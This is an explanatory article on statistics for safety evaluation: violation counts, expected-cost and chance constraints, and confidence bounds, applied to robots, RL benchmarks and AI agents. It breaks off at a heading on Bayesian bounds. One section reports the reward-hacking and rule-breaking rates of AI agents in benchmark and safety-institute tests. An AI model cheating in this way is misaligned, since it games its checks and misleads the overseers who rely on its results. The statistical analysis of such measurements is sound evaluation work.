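# Violation counts and chance-constraint guarantees in safety evaluation

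## Episodes, violations and three kinds of safety claim

In the safety testing of learned systems, a violation count is the number of test runs in which the system broke a safety limit, as in "no collisions in 100 runs". A chance constraint is a requirement that the probability of a run breaking the limit not exceed a stated tolerance, say 1%. Engineers apply both to robots, to controllers for vehicles and power grids, and to software agents built on AI models. A count of zero does not prove that the requirement holds, because the count covers only past runs and the requirement covers every run the system might make. Inferring from the count that the requirement holds takes a statistical argument, whose assumptions can fail.

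Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This section introduces the terms with an invented example, a warehouse robot that had no collisions in 100 test episodes.

### The warehouse robot

The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions, usually a trained neural network that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. An episode is one complete test run from a sampled starting situation. For example, the test software might scatter shelves, pallets and people at random, place the robot among them and have it fetch crates for 1,000 time steps. The episode's cost, C, is the number of steps on which the robot is touching something it should not touch. The budget, d, is the highest cost an episode is allowed, and an episode with C > d is a violation. If the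 budget is zero, a single step of contact makes the episode a violation.

The numbers follow Safety Gym, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) ran episodes of 1,000 steps, counted the steps with an unsafe interaction, and limited the average count to 25 per episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) still uses the same episode length and limit.

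Cost varies from episode to episode even when the policy does not. Tetteh and Fleming tested their policies with no randomness in the choice of action, but each new episode had a new layout, and some layouts are harder than others. Violations are therefore described by a probability. The violation probability, p = P(C > d), is the chance that an episode drawn from the stated test distribution is a violation. The test distribution is the procedure the software uses to generate episodes. Because p depends on both the policy and the test distribution, the same robot has a different p in a more crowded warehouse. A second robot trained from a different random number (a different seed) usually has a different p too, because its training produces a different policy.

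### Count, average and probability

The plainest claim about the robot is the observed count. If the n test episodes have costs C₁, …, Cₙ, then

k = the number of episodes i with Cᵢ > d,

and k/n is the observed violation rate. For the robot, with a budget of zero, k = 0 and n = 100. In words: none of these hundred episodes contained a contact. Anyone with the logs can check this, and it stays true whatever the robot does next. It does not fix p, which nobody can observe. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) draws the same line between a true error rate and the error rate in a sample. A robot that collides in 2% of episodes still has a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of getting through a hundred of them without a collision.

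An expected-cost constraint is a requirement on the average:

E[C] ≤ d.

This means the mean cost over all the episodes that the test distribution could produce is at most d. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this does not guarantee that each episode stays within d. Experimenters cannot measure the mean directly, because that would take infinitely many episodes, so they estimate it from the ones they have.

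A chance constraint limits how often episodes go over budget:

P(C > d) ≤ δ, or in short p ≤ δ.

A chance constraint requires that at most a fraction δ of episodes be violations, so the tolerance δ is the largest violation probability allowed. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, write the same condition as a probability of at least 1 − δ that the cost stays within d, and they give later steps less weight than earlier ones. The condition depends on the full distribution of episode costs, so training a policy to meet it requires specialized methods.

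With a budget of zero, the expected-cost constraint requires contact to have probability zero, because costs cannot be negative and any chance of contact would make their mean positive. The chance constraint with the same budget still allows contact in up to a fraction δ of episodes.

Expected-cost constraints come from the constrained Markov decision process framework. A Markov decision process models step-by-step choice using states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the state that follows. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), Altman studied a controller with several objectives, which minimizes one cost while keeping others within limits. The publisher, Routledge, lists delays, losses and throughput as examples of these objectives. Averages suit this model because the mean total cost is a sum over all state-action pairs of each pair's cost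 multiplied by how often the policy is expected to visit it. When the transition probabilities are known, the whole problem therefore reduces to a linear program, a type of optimization problem with well-understood solution methods. Ray and colleagues called the framework the "de-facto standard" for constrained reinforcement learning and mentioned chance constraints as an extension of it. The expected-cost form is still used, for instance in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a policy counts as feasible if its expected cumulative cost stays within a threshold.

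### Where the average and the probability disagree

Suppose a rare fault makes the robot jam itself against a shelf on the first step in 2% of episodes and grind there for all 1,000 steps. In the other 98% it touches nothing. Its mean cost is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which satisfies an expected-cost constraint with a limit of 25. With a budget of 25, its violation probability is 2%, twice what a chance constraint with δ = 1% allows. A warehouse that ran 500 such episodes a day would see about ten jams daily.

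The average passes because the harmless episodes offset the harmful ones. *SteinGate* (2026) gives this weakness as its reason for looking beyond expected cost. Simulated robots show the same pattern. Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 test episodes for each trained policy and compared the mean cost with the mean over the worst ten episodes, a measure known as conditional value at risk. On a navigation task, policies from a standard algorithm, constrained policy optimization, had a mean cost of 19, within the limit of 25, but their worst ten episodes averaged 139. On a box-pushing task, policies from Tetteh and Fleming's own method had a mean cost of 20, the same as the jamming robot's, and a worst-ten average of 204, so practically all of the cost fell in a tenth of the episodes. Neither set of policies did much of its task. The worst-ten averages measure how bad the worst episodes were, but they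 do not give the violation probability, since an average of 204 could come from ten moderate violations or from a few extreme ones.

A chance constraint can also hold when an expected-cost limit fails. If the robot brushes against the same door frame for 26 steps in every episode, each episode has a cost of 26. A chance constraint with a budget of 30 then holds for any tolerance, since no episode exceeds 30, but the mean is 26, so an expected-cost limit of 25 fails. The same can happen when the budget and the expected-cost limit are both 25. If 99% of episodes have a cost of 20 and 1% have a cost of 1,000, the mean is 29.8, which breaks the expected-cost limit, but the probability of exceeding the budget is exactly 1%, so a chance constraint with δ = 1% holds.

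| Episode costs | Mean cost | Expected-cost limit of 25 | Violation probability | Chance constraint, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% cost 1,000, the rest 0 | 20 | holds | 2% (budget 25) | fails |
| All cost 26 | 26 | fails | 0 (budget 30) | holds |
| 99% cost 20, 1% cost 1,000 | 29.8 | fails | 1% (budget 25) | holds |
| 25 in every 26 cost 26, the rest 0 | 25 | holds | 96% (budget 25) | fails |

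The third row shows a weakness of chance constraints, which is that they ignore the size of a violation. Episodes with costs of 26 and 1,000 each count as one violation, so a policy can meet the constraint and still do a great deal of damage in the few episodes that go over budget. Where severity matters, a designer has to limit it separately. In the last row, the mean is exactly at its limit although nearly every episode is over budget, which is about as misleading as an average can be in this setting.

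A strict enough limit on the average cost does imply a chance constraint. Every violation has a cost above d, so violations alone contribute at least p × d to the mean, and p can be at most E[C]/d. With a budget of 25, guaranteeing a p of at most 1% this way requires a mean cost of at most 0.25, a hundredth of the usual limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the corresponding inequality for a budget of zero: the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. However, such a limit also rules out policies that would have met the chance constraint. When Lu and Yi compared the two on a simulated power grid with a battery, the tightened average excluded the best policy that the chance constraint allowed, which lowered the return slightly, from 4.464 to 4.455.

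### Tolerance and confidence

"At most 1% of episodes are violations, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities, which readers often confuse. The 1% is the tolerance δ, an upper limit on the fraction of the robot's future episodes that go over budget under the test distribution. The 95% is the confidence, 1 − β, and it concerns the data and the procedure. If the whole test were repeated many times, with fresh episodes and the same statistical rule each time, the rule would produce a false statement in at most a fraction β of the repetitions, here 5%.

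One crude rule is to declare that p ≤ 1% whenever 100 episodes pass without a violation. If the robot's true violation probability is 2%, about 13% of such tests will have no violations and lead to a false declaration. The worst case is a true probability just above 1%, where the chance of a false declaration is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The rule therefore has a β of roughly 37% and a confidence of only 63%. Running more test episodes would reduce β for the same δ, but only a better policy or an easier warehouse would reduce p.

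*Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025), a work in control theory, separates the same two sources of randomness, the future case and the sampled data. Learning theorists call guarantees of this type "probably approximately correct", a phrase that also reflects this distinction. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately correct" to the violation probability that the guarantee allows.

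Notation makes the confusion worse. Lu and Yi write δ for the tolerance and ζ for the error rate of the procedure. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead uses δ to bound the procedure's error rate, and its main safety theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning. The theorem guarantees an expected-cost constraint, so one can be highly confident that the average cost is within its limit without having any chance constraint. The phrase "safe with high probability" is therefore ambiguous until one knows what is random and what "safe" means.

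### The requirement and the evidence for it

A policy either satisfies a chance constraint or doesn't, whether or not anyone has tested it. A certificate is evidence that the policy satisfies the constraint. It states that p is at most δ and names the confidence level, the assumptions and the test distribution. To get one, testers usually use the data to compute an upper confidence bound, a number that is at least p with confidence 1 − β. They can issue the certificate if this bound is at most δ.

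A robot that fails the requirement can still obtain a certificate through a lucky sample, with probability at most β. A small or unlucky sample can also keep a robot that meets the requirement from being certified. Lu and Yi allow for this in one of their algorithms, which tests each trained candidate on fresh episodes and accepts it only if the upper confidence bounds are within the tolerances. Otherwise it returns "unresolved", because failing to certify a policy does not show that it is unsafe.

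The warehouse robot's hundred clean episodes support a certificate, though a weaker one than the count might suggest. As a rule of thumb, n episodes without a violation give an upper bound of about 3/n on the violation rate at 95% confidence. The tester can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the robot touches something in at most about 3% of episodes, provided that the hundred episodes were independent draws from the test software's layouts and that nobody has changed the policy since. A warehouse owner whose tolerance is 1% does not yet know whether the robot meets it.

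## Why safety studies report violation counts

Published safety results usually give a count, a rate or an average with no upper confidence bound, like the warehouse robot's result of no collisions in 100 episodes. This is partly habit, because a 2019 benchmark established early on which numbers researchers would report. Counting also has advantages that adequately explain why researchers rarely offer a formal guarantee, but not why so many also leave out a confidence interval. Calculating one takes little more than the number of violations and the number of episodes.

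### How a violation rate is made

Researchers first have to decide what counts as unsafe. In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 rules for simulated robot arms that do kitchen and tabletop tasks. One rule requires the arm to keep a steady grip on an object until it lets go. Another forbids the arm to pick up ready-to-eat food after touching raw food until the arm has been sanitized. A monitoring program reads the simulator's records 20 times per simulated second and flags each breach. Contact with a forbidden object counts only if it lasts more than 20 frames, or one second. With that limit, the program agreed with a human reviewer on all 100 cases checked, but with a 40-frame limit, agreement fell to 75%.

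The next choice is the unit. Suppose the warehouse robot completes 100 episodes of 1,000 steps and passes a person 20 times in each. In ten of the episodes it bumps into someone once, and each bump lasts five steps. These runs give three correct violation rates: 10% of episodes, 0.5% of passes, and 0.05% of time steps.

Huang and colleagues define a rate for each of these units:

- The violation rate per episode is the number of episodes in which the arm broke at least one rule, divided by the number of episodes.
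- Violations per triggered event are V/N. N is the number of occasions on which a rule came into force, for example because the arm gripped something, and V is the number of violations that followed.
- The exposure rate is the average over episodes of U/H, where U is the number of time steps spent in violation and H is the length of the episode.

The choice of unit changes how large the problem looks. As the tasks lengthened from single actions to long sequences, the violation rate per episode rose from 12% to 60%, while violations per triggered event rose from about 0.03 to about 0.075. Longer tasks give the arm more chances to break a rule, and the per-episode rate includes that effect. Huang and colleagues also tested three published versions of one model, each trained differently. Task success ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations per triggered event stayed near 0.05. The most successful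 version still broke a rule in 35.5% of episodes. The 35.5% figure needs some caution, because in a separate experiment with safety prompts they report an "overall violation rate" of 71.8% for the same version and do not define the term there.

Some violation rates can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities. For the contamination rule, a single contact with raw food can lead to several violations, and the arms committed between 1.15 and 1.96 violations per triggered event.

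With a budget of zero, the violation rate per episode estimates p. Deriving it from a rate per occasion is unreliable because real breaches cluster. If an arm broke a rule on 5% of occasions, independently each time, an episode with ten occasions would contain a violation about 40% of the time. But in Huang and colleagues' larger test suite, an arm that broke the collision rule at all in an episode broke it 3.1 to 4.5 times on average, depending on the policy, so the breaches fell in fewer episodes than independence would predict. The per-episode rate can also make an arm look safe because it stalled early and met few occasions, so Huang and colleagues also measure what share of a task's rules the arm ever brought into force.

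The last steps are to run the episodes and combine the results. In the larger suite, each policy attempted 50 tasks 50 times, for a total of 2,500 episodes. A pooled rate depends on both the policy and the mix of tasks. If a policy has a rate of 12% on short tasks and 60% on long ones, a test with more long tasks will give it a worse pooled rate.

### The convention from Safety Gym

Before 2019, researchers who trained policies under constraints had no agreed way to compare their methods. Some plotted average cost during training and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often the system entered an unwanted state during learning. Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, built Safety Gym to give the field a shared test. Its 18 constrained environments combine three simulated robots, three tasks and two hazard densities.

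They mentioned chance constraints as a possible extension, but their experiments used an expected-cost constraint. They recorded the average return per episode, the average total cost per episode and the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of time steps.

Ray and colleagues called the cost rate "potentially controversial" but gave several arguments for it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. Researchers can use it to compare training runs of different lengths, which they cannot do with a total. It includes every cost, whereas a sum of constraint violations includes only the excess over the limit. It is also easy to compare with the limit. If episodes have 1,000 steps and the limit is 25, a cost rate of at most 0.025 means that the average cost per training episode was within the limit.

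Ray and colleagues also acknowledged weaknesses in the cost rate. A very long training run can average out a bad start, and a run whose costs swing widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one. For example, a robot whose episodes alternate between costs of 0 and 50 has the same cost rate, 0.025, as a robot with a cost of 25 in every episode. With a budget of 25, the first robot exceeds the budget in half its episodes and the second never does. They considered the steady run clearly better but still thought the cost rate was a good measure on balance.

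The cost rate suited the study's purpose, which was to measure the harm a robot does while it learns. It covers every step of one training run, so it needs no confidence interval as a description of that run. The average cost of the finished policy does need one, because it is estimated from a limited number of episodes. So does any conclusion about which algorithm is safer, which here rested on three seeds per environment. The researchers averaged the results over environments and seeds into one score per algorithm. A score of 0 means that average costs stayed within the limit, and a score of 1 means that they exceeded it by as much as those of a standard algorithm trained with no constraint. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty on costs during training, scored 0.026, while constrained policy optimization scored 0.593. Readers can use these scores to rank the algorithms, but not to work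 out a violation probability.

Later benchmarks kept most of this. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, found that trained policies are evaluated using average episode cost in both Safety-Gymnasium, an extension of Safety Gym, and GUARD, another benchmark suite. GUARD also uses the cost rate. They do not list violation probability among the existing metrics. They objected that an average treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. They proposed measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps, and illustrated it with two paths of similar total cost whose longest stretches were eight and three steps. This measures how long a violation lasts, but not how probable one is. To test their own finished policies, they ran 100 episodes and averaged over three seeds.

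### Episode numbers in 2026

The number of test episodes still varies widely. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated power-grid tasks, is at the low end. It trains policies from five seeds and tests each policy on 10 to 50 episodes, depending on the task. It reports means with 95% confidence intervals across the seeds, which describe how much the average result varies between trained policies. These intervals do not bound the violation probability of any single policy.

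In one task, the policy schedules 54 generators for a day in half-hour steps. Policies trained only to save money overloaded power lines in 36% of evaluations. Policies trained with adaptive penalties for violations did so in 6% and never ran short of reserve power. The drop in overloads is large, but the lack of reserve shortages is weaker evidence than it looks. At 95% confidence, a policy with no violations in 10 episodes could still have a violation probability of up to 26%. With no violations in 50 episodes, the probability could still be up to 6%.

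Pan and colleagues give their rates "over all evaluations", which does not specify whether 6% refers to days or to half-hours. A day has 48 half-hours, so if 6% of these had an overload, independently of each other, about 95% of days would contain at least one. Overloads would probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but the two readings would still differ greatly.

In *SB-TRPO*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) aimed for zero violations on Safety Gymnasium tasks. For each of five seeds, they averaged costs over the latest 50 episodes of training. Fifty episodes of 1,000 steps would take two or three rounds of training, so this average can mix successive versions of a policy. They also reported a "safety probability", the share of episodes with zero cost, which is 1 minus the observed violation rate for a budget of zero. With their method, it ranged from 0.47 on a button-pressing task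 to 1.0 on a task with a speed limit. Constrained policy optimization reached 0.93 on a box-pushing task, but with a negative reward, so those robots were safe mainly because they did little of the task.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) reports the largest test in this group, with about 2,400 episodes for each type of agent. The agents play Craftax, a survival game, under ethical rules that are profitable to break. One rule forbids killing harmless creatures, which are easy food. The game's achievement flags register only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so the researchers counted the deaths directly. They then compared how often agents with similar returns killed more than one creature in an episode.

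| What training penalized or limited | Mean return | Kills per 1,000 steps | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills in each episode | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% |
| Average kills over all episodes | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% |
| Every kill, by a fixed amount | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% |

The agent with a limit on its average looks slightly better than the agent with a budget for each episode when measured by kills per step, but it goes over that budget about three times as often. The difference was larger under a rule that limits how much wood an agent may cut, at 55% of episodes against 10%, although Singh and colleagues consider that a weaker test in other respects.

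This many episodes make small rates measurable. The 0.4% rate corresponds to about 10 episodes and the 1.3% rate to about 31, which gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.2% to 0.8% and 0.9% to 1.8%. These intervals treat each agent type's episodes as coming from one policy, although each type had three seeds. With only 50 episodes each, there would be about a two-in-five chance that neither agent had any violations, and a reader would then see no difference between them.

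### Cheating rates of AI agents

Evaluators of AI agents report the same kind of figure. On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how a task is checked to get credit without doing the work. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. The highest rates in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* are 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

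Neither the press release nor the two articles give the number of runs, which is needed to compute a confidence interval. A rate of 0.8% could be one run in 125 or 20 runs in 2,500. The 95% interval for one in 125 is about 0.02% to 4.4%, which includes the rate of the two Claude models, while 20 in 2,500 narrows it to 0.5% to 1.2%. Gray Swan describes the underlying results as publicly accessible, so readers could compute the intervals if those results include run counts. Even then, repeated runs of 25 scenarios provide less information than the same number of runs on different scenarios.

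TechRadar quotes the company as aiming for a rate "very close to 0%" because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. This target is close to a chance constraint, but it has no numerical tolerance.

One published count does allow us to calculate a confidence interval. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tasks and recorded the runs in which they tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 18%. The rates for two later OpenAI models, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, are both within that interval, so these results are weak evidence that the later models cheat less.

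The interval accounts only for chance variation between runs. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating, and that monitor can miss cases, so AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the rates as lower bounds. More runs would narrow the interval but would not recover the missed cases.

### Do the reasons for counting hold up?

Counting violations needs no mathematical model of the system. Huang and colleagues state this as an advantage of their benchmark, which works on any policy without access to its internals. Kanwar and colleagues criticize shielding, in which a separate mechanism steps in when a policy proposes an unsafe action, because it typically requires an accurate model of how the environment behaves and can be resource-intensive. Such a model is hard to obtain for a neural network that moves an arm among loose kitchen objects. That is a good reason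 not to offer a mathematical proof of safety, but it doesn't justify leaving out an interval, which requires only the two counts and the assumption that the episodes are independent draws from the same test distribution.

A count also covers the whole system. If the camera misreads a scene, the network picks a bad action or an object slips, any resulting violation is counted. Researchers seldom state this reason, so it is partly an inference, but Huang and colleagues come close when they criticize earlier benchmarks for checking a robot's plans and high-level commands instead of its actual movements. It is a fair reason to prefer counts to proofs about single components. In a simulation, though, a count covers only what the simulator contains. Huang and colleagues' monitor reads exact positions and contacts from the simulator, and they warn that it would be less reliable with real sensors.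 An interval computed from the same episodes covers the same parts of the system as the count.

Many researchers want to know which of several methods is safer, and for that they need a common measure more than an absolute probability. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym partly because no such measure existed. If only the ranking matters, there is no tolerance to meet and no need for a certificate. The choice of unit may also matter less, since Huang and colleagues found that their policies ranked in the same order whether measured per episode or per triggered event. But comparison makes uncertainty intervals more necessary, because without them a reader cannot tell whether a method did better because it is safer or by chance, as with the three OpenAI models in AISI's tests.

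Ray and colleagues recommended a smaller set of six environments because training on all 18 with several seeds takes so much computing power. Applying the same reason to the small number of test episodes is an inference, and a weak one for simulated systems, where testing takes far less computing than training. Singh and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps, which took about three hours, and tested it for some 262,000 steps, which would take about three seconds at the same speed. In the generator-scheduling task from Pan and colleagues, 50 test episodes come to 2,400 steps, compared with 20 million steps of training. Habit and an interest in averages seem more likely explanations for the small number of test episodes in simulated systems.

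Each run of a physical robot, or of an AI agent on a long task, takes real time or money. Certifying even a 1% tolerance at 95% confidence requires 299 episodes without a violation, so the time or expense can be a good reason not to certify. Computing the interval requires no more runs, and the interval is most useful when there are few runs.

Chance constraints are also harder to optimize than averages. Kanwar and colleagues wanted the probability of any unsafe event to be zero, but they called this intractable to enforce in general and trained for an expected cost of zero instead. The two goals are equivalent when training succeeds, since an average cost of zero rules out violations. But most of their policies did not reach zero, and above zero the average cost and the violation probability are different quantities. This difficulty explains why researchers train on averages, but it has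 no bearing on what they report, because anyone can count how often a finished policy goes over budget, however its designers trained it.

The most serious reason for withholding a guarantee is that nobody knows the conditions a system will meet in use. Pan and colleagues say that good results on their benchmark do not guarantee safe operation of a real grid, and Huang and colleagues do not claim that their violation rates carry over to other robots. When Pan and colleagues reduced power line capacity to 85%, the overload rate of the policies trained with penalties rose from 6% to 16%. When they raised demand by 15% instead, the rate rose to 9%. An interval around the original 6% would have applied only to the original conditions, but it would have shown how precisely 10 to 50 episodes per policy had measured the rate under those conditions.

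## How much confidence a violation count gives

The warehouse robot's hundred collision-free episodes are compatible with many violation probabilities. The true probability might be zero, 0.1% or even 2%, but it is very unlikely to be 10%, because a robot that collides in a tenth of its episodes would almost certainly have done so within a hundred. An upper confidence bound marks where the implausible values start. The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and have the same violation probability p, which may not be true of real trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as possible causes of correlation between robot trials.

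### A run with no violations

If each episode independently has probability p of a violation, the chance of no violations in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls quickly as p rises. Over 100 episodes, that chance is 13% at p = 2%, 4.8% at p = 3% and 0.6% at p = 5%.

A tester who accepts an error rate of β can rule out every p for which a clean run would have had a probability below β. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = β, so the upper confidence bound is

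1 − β^(1/n).

With β = 5% and n = 100, the upper bound on the violation probability p is 2.95%. If p were higher, a run with no violations would have a probability below 5%, so the tester would rarely claim falsely that p is at most 2.95%.

The rule of thumb 3/n comes from taking logarithms. The borderline p satisfies n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n. The exact bound is always a little lower than 3/n, so the approximation is cautious.

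Doctors have used the 3/n rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 operations without a death or complication. At 30 patients, the rule gives 10%, against an exact bound of 9.5%. For smaller samples, Browne (2002) proposed 3/(n + 1.7) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*. For ten clean episodes, this gives 25.6%, slightly below the exact bound of 25.9%, while 3/n gives 30%.

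| Episodes, all clean | One-sided 95% bound | 3/n | Upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.04% |

The last column is higher because a two-sided interval divides its 5% error allowance between the two ends. After a run with no violations, its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. The lower limit is always zero after such a run, so the half of the allowance set aside for it is wasted. A one-sided bound is the natural choice for a chance constraint, which only limits p from above. But published intervals are often two-sided, so a reader comparing bounds from different studies needs to check which kind each one is.

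### How many clean episodes a tolerance requires

Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean episodes, n, needed to bring the bound down to a tolerance δ. It is ln β / ln(1 − δ), rounded up to a whole number.

| Tolerance δ | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

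Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more episodes, while a tolerance ten times stricter takes ten times as many. At 500 episodes a day, the warehouse could show a violation probability of at most 1% in less than a day without violations, but 0.01% would take two months. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which uses the same formula at 90% confidence, calls the guarantees from modest samples meaningful. That is fair for the 20% and 5% tolerances it considers, which take 11 and 45 cases without violations.

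These numbers assume a test with no violations, but a robot that meets its requirement can still have one. A robot with p = 0.5%, half the tolerance of 1%, would complete 299 episodes without a violation only 22% of the time. With p = 0.1%, it would do so 74% of the time. A tester who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs a robot much safer than the requirement, or a longer test that allows a few violations.

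A record can also be clean because violations went undetected. If a monitor catches a share s of violations, each episode produces a recorded violation with probability s × p, so the upper bound on the violation rate p is the usual bound divided by s. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a study of records from AI agents, uses this adjustment to calculate how many transcripts to review. With perfect detection, 59 clean transcripts would put the violation rate below 5% at 95% confidence. The study's assumed detection rates, 80% for human graders and 50% for automated scanners, raise the requirement to about 75 and 120 transcripts.

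### One violation or more

The same reasoning works for any count. Take the observed k, and find the p at which a result that good or better would have a probability of exactly β:

P(X ≤ k) = β, where X is the number of violations in n episodes.

The solution is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. When k is zero, the left side is (1 − p)ⁿ again, so the zero-violation bound is a special case. For larger k there is no simple formula, but statistical software can compute the bound as the 1 − β quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *CORE-RL* (2026) computes it this way for learned policies tested under added noise.

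Suppose the robot has one violation in 100 episodes. At p = 4.66%, the chance of no violations is 0.85% and the chance of exactly one is 4.15%, which add up to 5%. The one violation therefore raises the bound by more than half, from 2.95% for a run with no violations to about 4.7%.

Longer tests bring the upper bound closer to the observed rate. With 12 violations in 500 episodes, the observed rate is 2.4% and the upper bound is 3.86%. That bound is higher than the one from the clean run of 100, but the longer test is more conclusive about a tolerance of 1%. The same method gives a lower bound of about 1.4%, also at 95% confidence, so the 12 violations are good evidence that the robot exceeds the tolerance, while 100 clean episodes are too few to establish whether it does.

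A tester can plan for a few violations by running more episodes. Getting the bound down to 1% takes 299 episodes with no violations, 473 with one, 628 with two and 773 with three. The tester has to fix the number of episodes in advance. Someone who starts with 299 and adds more whenever a violation pushes the bound above 1% has several chances to pass, so the real error rate is above 5%.

With a fixed number of episodes, the Clopper–Pearson bound keeps its error rate at or below β for every p. The actual rate is usually somewhat lower, because the count takes only whole values and so the rate cannot equal β exactly for every p. *Physical AI* describes a randomized version that is somewhat less conservative, which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the number of successes. Two testers with identical results could then publish different bounds, which is awkward for a safety claim.

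### The normal approximation and the Wilson interval

The formula in most introductory textbooks is the normal approximation:

k/n ± 1.96 × √( (k/n)(1 − k/n) / n ).

The Wald interval estimates the spread of the observed rate from the rate itself, so when k is zero it runs from 0% to 0%, whether there were ten episodes or ten thousand. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article on medical trials, points out that the common approximate methods cannot be used when there are no adverse events, and that such studies often gave no interval. The formula also fails for 1 violation in 100 episodes, where it gives an interval from −0.95% to 2.95%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is far below the two-sided Clopper–Pearson limit of 5.4%.

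The Wilson interval fixes this by calculating the spread from each candidate value of p. It keeps every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). After 100 clean episodes, p = 3% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The observed rate of zero is 1.76 standard errors away, so 3% stays in the interval. With z = 1.96, the two ends are

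[ k/n + z²/(2n) ± z √( (k/n)(1 − k/n)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

and after a clean run the upper one simplifies to z²/(n + z²).

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), in which language models set up the training of robot policies, uses these intervals for ten trials per task. The interval is 0% to 28% for 0 out of 10 and 2% to 40% for 1 out of 10. The 28% upper limit is between the two exact bounds for the same result of zero events in ten trials, which are 25.9% (one-sided) and 30.8% (two-sided).

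In a much larger study, *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) also chose the Wilson interval over Clopper–Pearson, because it is "tighter while remaining stable" when the observed rate is near 0 or 1. They scored 22,500 simulated episodes of robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An episode counted as unsafe if the arm broke any limit that applied to the task, such as a contact force of 200 newtons or pushing a bystander object 5 millimeters. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but broke a limit in 18% to 28% of episodes.

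Their reason, that the Wilson interval is tighter, holds for the smallest samples in the benchmark. One policy broke no limit in 20 attempts at picking a bowl off a stove, which gives an upper bound on the violation probability of 16.1% with the Wilson interval and 16.8% with the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. But when there are no violations in more than 45 episodes, the Wilson bound is slightly higher. At 0 of 100, it is 3.7%, compared with 3.6% for Clopper–Pearson. On one of the benchmark's tabletop suites, no policy exceeded the joint torque limit in any of its 200 episodes, for which the bounds are 1.88% for Wilson and 1.83% for Clopper–Pearson.

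Such small differences hardly affect a benchmark whose overall violation rates are around 20% or more. They matter more for a certificate, because the Wilson interval contains the true p only about 95% of the time on average, and less often for some values of p. After 100 clean episodes, its one-sided version gives an upper bound of 2.63%, below the exact 2.95%. A robot with p = 2.7% would complete 100 clean episodes 6.5% of the time, so the tester would wrongly declare that p is at most 2.63% more often than the stated error rate of 5%.

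### Bayesian bounds

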